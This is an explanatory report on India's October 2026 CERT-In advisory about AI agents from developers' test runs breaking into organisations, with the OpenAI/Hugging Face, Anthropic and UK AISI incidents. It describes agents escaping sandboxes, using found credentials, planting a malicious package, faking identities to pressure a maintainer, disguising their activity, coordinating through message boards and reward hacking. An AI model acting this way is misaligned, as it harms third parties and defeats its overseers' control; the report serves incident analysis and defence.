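# India's October 2026 report of AI agents breaching its organisations, and similar reports from other countries

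## AI agents, test runs and how an incident becomes a national report

On 15 October 2026 India's national agency for cybersecurity incidents, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), reported that AI agents had entered the computer systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. AI companies were running the agents for research and evaluation, and the agents had gone beyond the tasks their developers set. CERT-In published the report, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors", among the *Advisories* on its website. It was India's first official account of this kind, according to *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already described intrusions by their own agents. Australia's government had also disclosed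 one.

### What an AI agent is

A chatbot answers questions. An AI agent can also search the internet, use software, open files and work through a website with little human help, as Seth (2026) explained to Indian newspaper readers in *When AI agents go rogue*. Both may use the same underlying model. A surrounding program turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model writes out its next action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next action. This loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it.

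Suppose a researcher asks, in one sentence, how much a government spent on a certain medicine last year. A chatbot without tools can answer only from what it learned in training. An agent runs a search, opens the health department's statistics page, fills in the form for that medicine and year, downloads the file, adds up the twelve monthly figures and writes the answer, without the researcher approving any of the steps.

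If the form returns an error, the agent may try another page or report that it failed. A model that is good enough at computer security may also probe the form for a way around the error. In the loop these are all next steps, and nothing in the loop marks the point at which looking up a public figure becomes breaking in. That limit has to come from the model's training, its instructions or technical controls around it. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health portal in June 2026 had a similar task. Seth writes that it was meant to find public information about medicines spending, and that it went on to non-public files when the portal did not supply it.

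CERT-In's definition of an agent includes the ability to act on the internet over extended periods, which matters for supervision. In July 2026 an agent system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A human overseer could not read each action at that rate.

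### Why developers test agents, and where

Companies that develop AI models and offer them to others, which CERT-In calls model providers, test the models in evaluation runs, where they give a model a task to measure or study what it does. Some runs measure how useful a model is for ordinary tasks, and others measure how dangerous it could be. Hacking is an obvious skill to test in the second kind, because a model that can break into systems would be useful to both criminals and defenders.

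Testers usually give the agent a practice target with a known weakness and see whether it gets in. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the agent has to retrieve text that the testers have hidden in the target. ExploitGym, the benchmark in use when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, has 898 tasks derived from real flaws in popular software. The two best models solved 157 and 120 of the tasks, according to the benchmark's May 2026 paper, quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

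Developers often run such tests with a model's protections lowered. OpenAI (2026) explained that it wanted to estimate the models' maximal abilities, so it left out the filters that stop its public products from pursuing dangerous hacking. Running without the safeguards of released models is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is reasonable, because if a model refuses every task, the tester learns nothing about what it could do for someone who had found a way past the refusals. But it also leaves one less layer of protection if another fails.

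That other layer is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program under test away from everything else. The targets inside a sandbox are copies, so breaking into them harms nobody. The same commands amount to an intrusion when they are run against a live system, which an organisation really uses and which holds real records. A sandbox also helps keep the test fair, because an agent with internet access might find the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI concluded that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test.

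In some test runs, the developer deliberately gives an agent access to the open internet instead of confining it to a sandbox. The Australian case began when OpenAI's research team used an internal model for internet-based research into public medicine spending, according to the prime minister's account in Hindustan Times' *First-ever known AI hack of govt system* (2026). Web research is hard to test offline because a frozen copy of a few sites lacks the broken forms and missing pages that make the real task difficult.

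In other runs, the models are connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that built the tests with it, had left the access on. The models mistook real organisations' systems for part of the exercise, according to Anthropic's statement, summarised in Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models found their own way out of a closed sandbox.

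These failures differ. A developer can quickly correct a wrong setting, but an agent that defeats its sandbox is a harder problem. An agent that goes too far during an intended web session has not defeated anything, because nothing was blocking its access. CERT-In describes the Indian cases as "research and evaluation activity on the internet", which fits an intended connection best but does not rule out the others. In July, Anthropic suspended the hacking tests that might reach the internet, and by October it had cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

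Many of the incidents also depend on exposed credentials, which are passwords or access keys left where outsiders can find them, for instance in program code that a company published without noticing it contained a key. An agent that finds such a key needs little hacking skill, because it can sign in the way an employee would. Its activity may then look normal in the organisation's monitoring. Finding the key does not give the agent permission to use it.

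### What "rogue" can mean

The press has mostly called these agents "rogue", but the word doesn't distinguish between situations where different parties are at fault.

An agent may exceed its task by taking unauthorised steps to complete a permissible request from its developer or user. CERT-In says that in the test-run cases, the models' actions "exceeded the authorization of their assigned tasks".

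A criminal may also deliberately use an agent to attack a victim, in which case the agent does what its operator wants. In the same document, CERT-In reported incidents in which attackers used freely available agent tools to break into Indian organisations for money. *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026), a Hindustan Times explainer, distinguished agents run by criminals from agents that strayed out of companies' safety tests.

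The word can also cover hijacking. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. The agent's owner is then a victim, along with whoever the agent harms. CERT-In listed prompt injection among the threats in its May 2026 guidance, according to *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026), a briefing by the Indian law firm JSA.

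The subject here is AI agents that exceed their task. Criminal use of AI appears only where CERT-In or the press presented the two together.

The victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell whether an agent strayed from its instructions or followed them, because the operator holds those instructions. When Hugging Face announced its intrusion, it knew that an agent had been involved, but not which model the agent ran on or what the model had been asked to do. OpenAI supplied that information five days later.

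"Rogue" also suggests that a system has a will of its own, which the evidence does not require. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. Seth, too, sees the danger in a system that pursues an objective in a way its makers did not foresee, and doubts that it lies in a system turning evil. An agent can also exceed its task without breaking in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic rated these as much less severe than its earlier intrusions. Readers can therefore learn little from a count of "rogue" incidents that combines them all.

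### CERT-In and the force of an advisory

Most large countries have a national cybersecurity agency that collects reports of attacks, helps victims contain them and warns others about what it has learned. India's is CERT-In, which operates under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act of 2000 provides for it. According to JSA, CERT-In coordinates the detection, prevention and mitigation of incidents, and can require organisations to report certain kinds, including unauthorised access.

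CERT-In can issue advisories and, under section 70B(6) of the Act, binding directions. An advisory describes a danger and recommends precautions, but an organisation that ignores them does not in itself break a rule. The best-known directions, dated 28 April 2022, require organisations to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours. The document of 15 October 2026 is an advisory. CERT-In rated it critical, but that rating refers to the severity of the danger and does not make the advisory binding.

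The six-hour rule is limited because an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. None of the Indian organisations in the test-run cases had noticed theirs. CERT-In knew of these intrusions only because the model providers told it, in what the agency calls voluntary disclosures.

### How an incident comes to light

Sometimes the breached organisation detects the agent itself. Hugging Face's security staff had detected the agent, stopped it and begun to reconstruct its movements by the time OpenAI contacted them. They recovered more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI says its security team had also noticed the anomalous activity. This is the best case, involving a technology company with its own security team and an agent that generated a lot of detectable activity.

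More often, the developer finds the incident in its own transcripts of evaluation runs, which record what the model wrote and did and can be searched long after the event. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, and it found three intrusions, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. A fourth incident turned up in August in a batch of transcripts that the search had missed.

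A developer's review can also come late. OpenAI found the Australian intrusion about two months after it happened and told the affected agency some weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own statement. The public learned of it from the prime minister, according to Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026).

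A government agency may also investigate incidents itself. CERT-In names two methods: forensic analysis, which works backwards from suspicious activity, and threat hunting, in which analysts look for traces of intruders without waiting for an alarm. Threat hunting uncovered the criminal campaign, while each test-run case came to light through a developer. In Canada, the national cyber centre investigated suspected agent activity against government websites and reported no sign of a compromise.

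The public record therefore depends heavily on the companies whose agents caused the incidents. It contains what they searched for, found and chose to report, so a company that never searched would appear to have had no incidents. Governments then decide what to publish. Australia named the company and the portal, whereas CERT-In combined several disclosures in one advisory and named neither the providers nor the organisations affected.

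### Main events, June to October 2026

- **18 June:** An OpenAI agent gains unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Seth).
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent and cannot yet identify the model (Willison).
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible.
- **30 July:** Anthropic reports three intrusions by Claude models during hacking tests.
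- **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovers the June access in Australia while reviewing earlier runs (Bot Mutiny).
- **9 September:** Anthropic reports a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, and mentions a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal (Bot Mutiny).
- **15 September:** Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity (Bot Mutiny).
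- **September:** Reports emerge of suspected agent activity against Canadian government websites (Seth).
- **23 September:** News breaks that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made the Australian breach public (Forlini).
- **9 October:** Anthropic reports further, milder unintended actions, some of them on US government websites.
- **15 October:** CERT-In issues its advisory on AI agents in Indian systems.

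## India: what CERT-In reported on 15 October 2026

CERT-In's advisory CIAD-2026-0049 covered both the test runs that went too far and a criminal campaign against Indian organisations. The agency introduced both as incidents "in which the attacker was an AI agent". That wording obscures a difference in responsibility, since nothing in CERT-In's account suggests that anyone at the AI companies asked for Indian records. The evidence for the test runs comes from what the companies told CERT-In.

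### What the agents under test reached

CERT-In received "multiple" disclosures, from more than one model provider. The providers' agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

CERT-In describes agents only reading data and does not report that they changed or deleted any. But when an agent reads a file, the contents are sent to the model, so the developer's transcript of the run normally includes them. Some of these confidential records may therefore have ended up in an AI company's files, although nobody there sought them.

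The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that CERT-In traced to application configuration, public code repositories and permissive cloud service roles.

Business software usually keeps its settings in configuration files, which may hold a database's address and password. If a company sets up its web server carelessly, outsiders can read those files. Public repositories, where developers share code, keep old versions of it. CERT-In found exposed keys in repository histories, among other places, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), a story from the news agency PTI. If a developer deletes a key from the current version, it is still in the history, so the company has to cancel the key.

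A cloud role is a set of permissions given to a program or an account, and it determines how much damage an intruder can do with a leaked key. Suppose an online shop has published the key of a small program that checks stock levels. If the program's role covers only the stock list, an intruder who uses the key can see only that list. But if the shop gave the role access to every database to save time, the intruder can also read the customer records.

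CERT-In also saw agents "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations", where re-deriving means working the credential out again from the exposed material. CERT-In does not define an operation, but it most likely means that different test runs arrived at the same credential. If so, the behaviour was not a one-off. The credential still worked when the agents came back to it, as one would expect if its owner did not know that anyone had used it. The developer had presumably not noticed either, or it could have blocked the second use.

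None of the organisations noticed the breaches. CERT-In withheld the number of organisations, so it is unclear how much this reveals about Indian security. Thirty organisations missing a breach would be much stronger evidence of a wider problem than three.

### The criminal campaign

The attackers that CERT-In found through its own threat hunting used what it calls "AI-native offensive-security frameworks". Offensive security means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. A framework bundles the tools for this, and in an AI-native framework an AI model chooses and runs them.

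These frameworks are open source, so anyone can download, alter and rename them. CERT-In says attackers keep misusing and rebranding them, and that a large number of copies are running on infrastructure in multiple countries. The agency concludes that ready-made intrusion tools are widely available. That seems right, but security firms can run the same software for paying clients, so the number of copies is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

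An open-source framework can often use a commercial model over the internet instead of an open one, and CERT-In does not identify the models in this campaign. The type of model affects prevention, because a company that runs a commercial model can watch for abuse and close the customer's account, but it has no such control over a model on the attacker's own machines.

With these tools, the time between first entry and final damage fell from days to a few hours. CERT-In also describes several agents working in parallel, for hours to days, towards one attacker's goals. The two time spans are compatible if the longer one includes the search for a way in, though CERT-In does not say this explicitly. A group of agents can explore many parts of a network at once and keep going overnight, while a human intruder has to read what he finds, decide what to try next and sleep. This leaves victims little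 time to respond. Indian organisations have six hours to report an incident to CERT-In, and an attack at this speed could be over before the report is due.

CERT-In found that organisations that had only partly repaired their systems suffered another, larger attack within days. A partial repair might close the page the intruder entered through but leave a stolen password valid. Before agents, an attacker might not have bothered to go back and check for such gaps. With an agent, a second attempt takes little effort, particularly if the attacker has kept a record of the first.

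These timings come only from the criminal campaign. *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*, Kanchwala's article in the Free Press Journal, reports in its account of the test runs that CERT-In described agents as finding and exploiting gaps faster and at greater scale than human attackers. But CERT-In's figures do not show how fast the agents under test moved. CERT-In observed those agents using one credential repeatedly.

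### The lapses that let the agents in

CERT-In calls the root weaknesses "conventional" in all the recent agent incidents it observed, the test runs and the crimes alike. The fullest list of them is in Deshmukh (2026), in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, a Japanese-language blog post that draws on an article in The Hindu:

- access keys left visible in source code
- old or experimental APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) that outsiders could still reach
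- keys to payment APIs stored as plain text, without encryption
- cloud roles with more permissions than the job required
- administration pages open to the internet, with no second proof of identity beyond a password

CERT-In's account of the test runs also mentions the visible keys and the cloud roles with broad permissions. It does not mention the payment keys, the forgotten APIs or the unprotected administration pages, so there is no good reason to think the agents under test used them. Payment keys would clearly be useful to an attacker seeking money.

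Deshmukh compares lapses of this kind to leaving the front door unlocked or writing a password on a sticky note. These mistakes and their remedies are familiar, and by CERT-In's account the agents did not rely on a new kind of hacking, which is somewhat encouraging for organisations. But such lapses persist because looking for them is tedious and most of them never harm the owner. A key left in a four-year-old version of some code was fairly safe when a person had to search for it, but it is much less safe when an agent can search the whole history as one small step in a task about something else.

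The word "conventional" also describes only how the agents got in, not why they tried. The criminals' motive is clear. In the test runs, an organisation had left a credential exposed, but an agent then used it without permission, and a developer had not prevented this. Better security in India would have stopped these particular intrusions, but the agents would have been just as ready to use the next credential they found. CERT-In therefore gave advice to both organisations and developers.

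### Advice to organisations

Kanchwala, citing the technology outlet Digit, writes that organisations should scan their code repositories and configuration files for exposed credentials, replace any compromised keys, remove applications they no longer use and limit cloud access to what each job needs. This advice closely matches the list of lapses. Replacing the keys is the most important step, because deleting an exposed key from a file does not stop it from working.

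An organisation that confirms unauthorised access should treat its systems as compromised until forensic checks have cleared them. The repeat attacks on partly repaired systems are a strong reason to do this. The precaution is also sensible when the only known intruder was a test agent, because the AI company may be truthful about what its agent read but cannot know whether anyone else found the same key earlier.

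Jaydeep Singh, general manager for India at the cybersecurity company Kaspersky, told PTI that organisations should treat AI agents as part of their attack surface (everything an attacker could try to exploit) from the first day, Kanchwala reports. That is reasonable advice for a company that installs its own agents, because an outsider might hijack them. It would have done little for the organisations in the test-run cases, where the agents belonged to someone else.

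### Advice to AI developers

CERT-In's central request to developers is to isolate research and evaluation work behind "default-deny network egress", a phrase that Deshmukh quotes. This means the network blocks all outgoing connections except those that someone has approved in advance. If a tester forgets to configure anything, the agent cannot reach the internet, as it could if connections were allowed by default.

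This would protect well against accidental connections, such as the one behind Anthropic's intrusions, but less well where the task itself requires the web. The OpenAI agent in Australia was looking for public medicines data, and any list of approved sites for that task would probably have included the government portal it went on to enter. A network filter of this kind controls only which sites an agent can reach, so it cannot restrict what the agent does on them. CERT-In describes the Indian runs as activity on the internet, so the same limit may apply to them.

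Some of the other requests that Kanchwala lists address this problem more directly. One is that developers use fake credentials in tests, so that a key the agent picks up there doesn't give it access to a real system. Another is that they block agents from reusing credentials that belong to third parties. This second request directly addresses what CERT-In saw in the disclosed cases, but it may be the hardest to carry out, because a filter has to recognise that a password belongs to someone else, and an agent doing legitimate work may have to handle passwords often. A developer can make this easier by giving the agent a short list of credentials it may use and blocking all others.

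CERT-In also wants each agent run to have a separate, short-lived identity. If ten runs share one account, an investigator who finds a suspicious login cannot easily tell which run made it. A separate identity links the login to a single transcript, and the agent's own access expires when the run ends. The logs should be tamper-resistant, because if an agent could alter the record of its run, the developer might never find an intrusion, and the Indian organisations had no other source of information about the intrusions.

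Finally, developers should promptly notify both the affected organisation and CERT-In. "Promptly" is open to interpretation, and in the Australian case OpenAI took some weeks to give notice after discovering the access. All of these recommendations are advisory, so disclosure remains voluntary.

### The warnings of April and May

CERT-In had warned of AI-driven attacks almost six months earlier, in a "high-severity" advisory (CIAD-2026-0020) issued on 26 April 2026 about frontier models, the most capable AI models. Such models could find software flaws, write code to exploit them, scout out targets and run multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). Claude Mythos is a model made by Anthropic.

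Lokmat Times' *CERT-In warns of rising AI-driven cyber threats amid ‘Mythos’ concerns* explained that earlier attacks of this complexity had needed a lot of human expertise and coordination. An AI system could now link several exploits across different platforms and move through a company's entire network. CERT-In was particularly worried about small and medium-sized firms, which have little money or staff for security. It urged them to install advanced threat detection, monitor their networks continuously and keep detailed logs for later investigation. Its website also offers them a separate set of 15 "elemental" controls.

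The April document was a forecast. OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an AI-written entry in its AI incident monitor, notes that the document described no specific incidents. At least one intrusion by an agent under test had already happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

On 25 May CERT-In (2026) followed with a 38-page blueprint on defending digital infrastructure against AI-assisted exploitation. CERT-In wrote it with hostile users in mind. According to JSA, it recognised that "threat actors" were using AI, including autonomous agents, to automate attacks and find vulnerabilities faster. Organisations had to prepare for exploitation at "machine speed", according to Digital Terminal's *CERT-In Mandates 12-Hour Fix Window as AI-Powered Cyber Threats Escalate*, and CERT-In used the same expression in October for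 what it had observed. The 12-hour window in that headline suggests how quickly CERT-In wanted organisations to act, but "mandates" is probably too strong, because CERT-In lists the blueprint on its website separately from its binding directions.

One of the blueprint's core principles was "zero trust", under which a system keeps checking who is using it and how, even after a successful login. The legal publisher Mondaq reports that CERT-In recommended continuous verification, session monitoring and access that depends on conditions, partly to limit the harm from compromised credentials. For example, an account might work only from a known device. These measures do not depend on the intruder's motive, so they could stop a thief using a stolen password or a test agent using one it found.

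The blueprint also covered attacks on AI systems themselves. According to Digital Terminal, these included poisoning training data and stealing models, as well as prompt injection, and the blueprint warned against uncontrolled use of public AI tools. Mondaq reports that organisations were also to adopt a "bill of materials" for their software. This inventory of components, which has a counterpart for AI, lets a company check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

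The criminal campaign that CERT-In reported in October fits these warnings well, since it was fast and automated and people were behind it. The test-run cases fit less well because the agents belonged to companies that did not intend to attack anyone. According to the OECD's summary, the April advice was for organisations, small firms and individuals. By October, CERT-In was also telling AI developers how to run their tests.

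CERT-In gave no dates for the intrusions, and some of them may have happened before the spring's advice on monitoring existed. It is therefore unclear whether the affected organisations ignored that advice.

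## Earlier disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute

OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute gave much more detail about their incidents than CERT-In did about the Indian ones. Between July and September 2026, they published timelines, counts and, in one case, a transcript, all before Australia's government announced a breach of its own systems.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

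ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running in July, measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which its customers use, and an internal research model that it never meant to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of what followed.

The agents left their sandbox through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied it with software packages, then entered Hugging Face using exposed credentials and flaws in how its servers processed datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets, collected keys to several internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours,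 they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had given a shorter list on 16 July, with only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was then still assessing the damage, so OpenAI's later list is probably the better guide to what the agents reached.

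In an update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They routed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read what was in the remaining two. OpenAI's models had entered "a few" more accounts during other evaluations. These small intrusions resemble CERT-In's cases more closely than the attack on Hugging Face does. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly, but the update did not name them or their countries.

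Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a compromise. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off this kind of filter for its test. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

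OpenAI was slower, although it had warnings. In May an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in the shared package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and left more, using the service as a message board. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call let the test continue. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. OpenAI blocked the weak points it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before agents escaped through a different flaw.

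After reading about the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether its data was safe. Three days later, while following up a separate alarm, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had been involved.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

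OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, did not accuse OpenAI of an attack and said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical review, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). Delangue asked OpenAI for computing resources worth $100 million to build cyber defences, and for the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

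OpenAI was less open about another episode. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events.

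### Anthropic's four incidents

Reuters, in its story in The Straits Times, counted "at least four" cases in 2026 in which Anthropic's models hacked outside systems. Anthropic also counts four, involving four models and seven test runs, all in Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, which were accidentally connected to the internet.

Anthropic began its first search of transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three of the incidents, and on 27 July it contacted the organisations, one of which it had trouble reaching. The earliest of the three dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic did not date each incident in its July report.

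In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to retrieve the hidden text from a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In its September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. CERT-In, by contrast, reported only that agents had read Indian data.

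Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company normally checks that the company names it invents are not in use, and describes the exercise with the clashing name as a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data. OpenAI reported a very similar case in a statement on outside testing. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target, again because of a mistaken internet connection. The two cases may well have involved the same exercise.

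Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so that the fictional company in its exercise would install it. It needed an email address to register an account. It first tried to get a phone number for the email sign-up, and to pay for the number it tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency. It then gave up and found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database.

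Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic rates as roughly as capable as Mythos 5. When it couldn't reach its practice target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it worked out that the system was real. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, and most of those runs continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

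In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after being unable to abort its task, according to Anthropic's brief summary. Anthropic found the case in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others and does not consider it more severe than they were.

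Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, although the first search had also seemed thorough until the fourth incident turned up.

Four is the number of incidents, one of which put malicious code on 15 systems. It does not include a case that involved an Anthropic model in someone else's test.

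### The British institute's test of Mythos 5

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. In late July it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for an agent to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and Sol had 35, so the difference in runs does not fully explain the gap.

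Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters. The agents did not break out of the institute's sandbox or attack its other systems.

The people affected were mostly users of GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. In the most serious case, an agent tried to covertly add malicious code to an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people, some containing harmful code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

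The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI was much faster than either company, but nobody had been watching the test itself, and general security monitoring caught the agent. An agent that did not use Tor might have continued for longer.

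Anthropic writes that in its four incidents Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, but that assessment does not cover AISI's test. When someone publicly challenged the proposed code in that test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

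The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so this is an official government disclosure. But CERT-In was reporting that other people's agents had entered Indian organisations, while AISI was reporting on agents it was running itself, which put the British government in OpenAI's position. AISI did not announce a breach of any British system, and it does not say which countries the people approached by the agents live in.

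### Why the agents went beyond their tasks

A stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools seems unlikely, although some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew whose agent had broken in, and OpenAI's report lists alarms that its own staff misjudged.

In many of these cases, the agent was stuck. ExploitGym has 198 tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and the benchmark's creators say that some of its tasks may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic's models also looked elsewhere when they could not reach their practice targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But other agents in AISI's test misbehaved even though they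 had what they needed to solve the task properly. A hopeless task therefore seems to make the behaviour more likely without being necessary for it.

The testers had also set few explicit limits. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. Clearer instructions appear to make such attacks less likely. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's agents attacked infrastructure outside the task less than a hundredth as often when run with the instructions and software of its public coding product.

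However, missing instructions cannot fully explain the Hugging Face case, because one agent found a way around OpenAI's network controls after they blocked its attempt to reach the internet.

OpenAI traces this readiness largely to training. When it reviewed past training runs, it found that models had been earning rewards for cheating, a problem known as reward hacking. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed off-limits infrastructure more often as one of the research model's training runs went on.

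Anthropic has changed its explanation of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Claude had repeatedly written that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this. In September it admitted that this had been a mistake. By then it had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did little to change its actions. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding transcript, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

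Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. This is more convincing than the July explanation because it rests on experiments as well as the model's own statements. Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in the model's training and found no single cause. Examples of the bias appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on, unlike the probing that OpenAI measured.

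AISI says that it cannot be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real, and that its analysis gives a mixed picture. There is little such doubt in OpenAI's account, since its agents went to the real site for the real answers.

OpenAI also describes the Hugging Face incident as an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That exact combination may be rare, but in the same month AISI saw agents from two companies go beyond a difficult task, and one of them also left messages for others. Anthropic's incidents did not depend on messages between agents.

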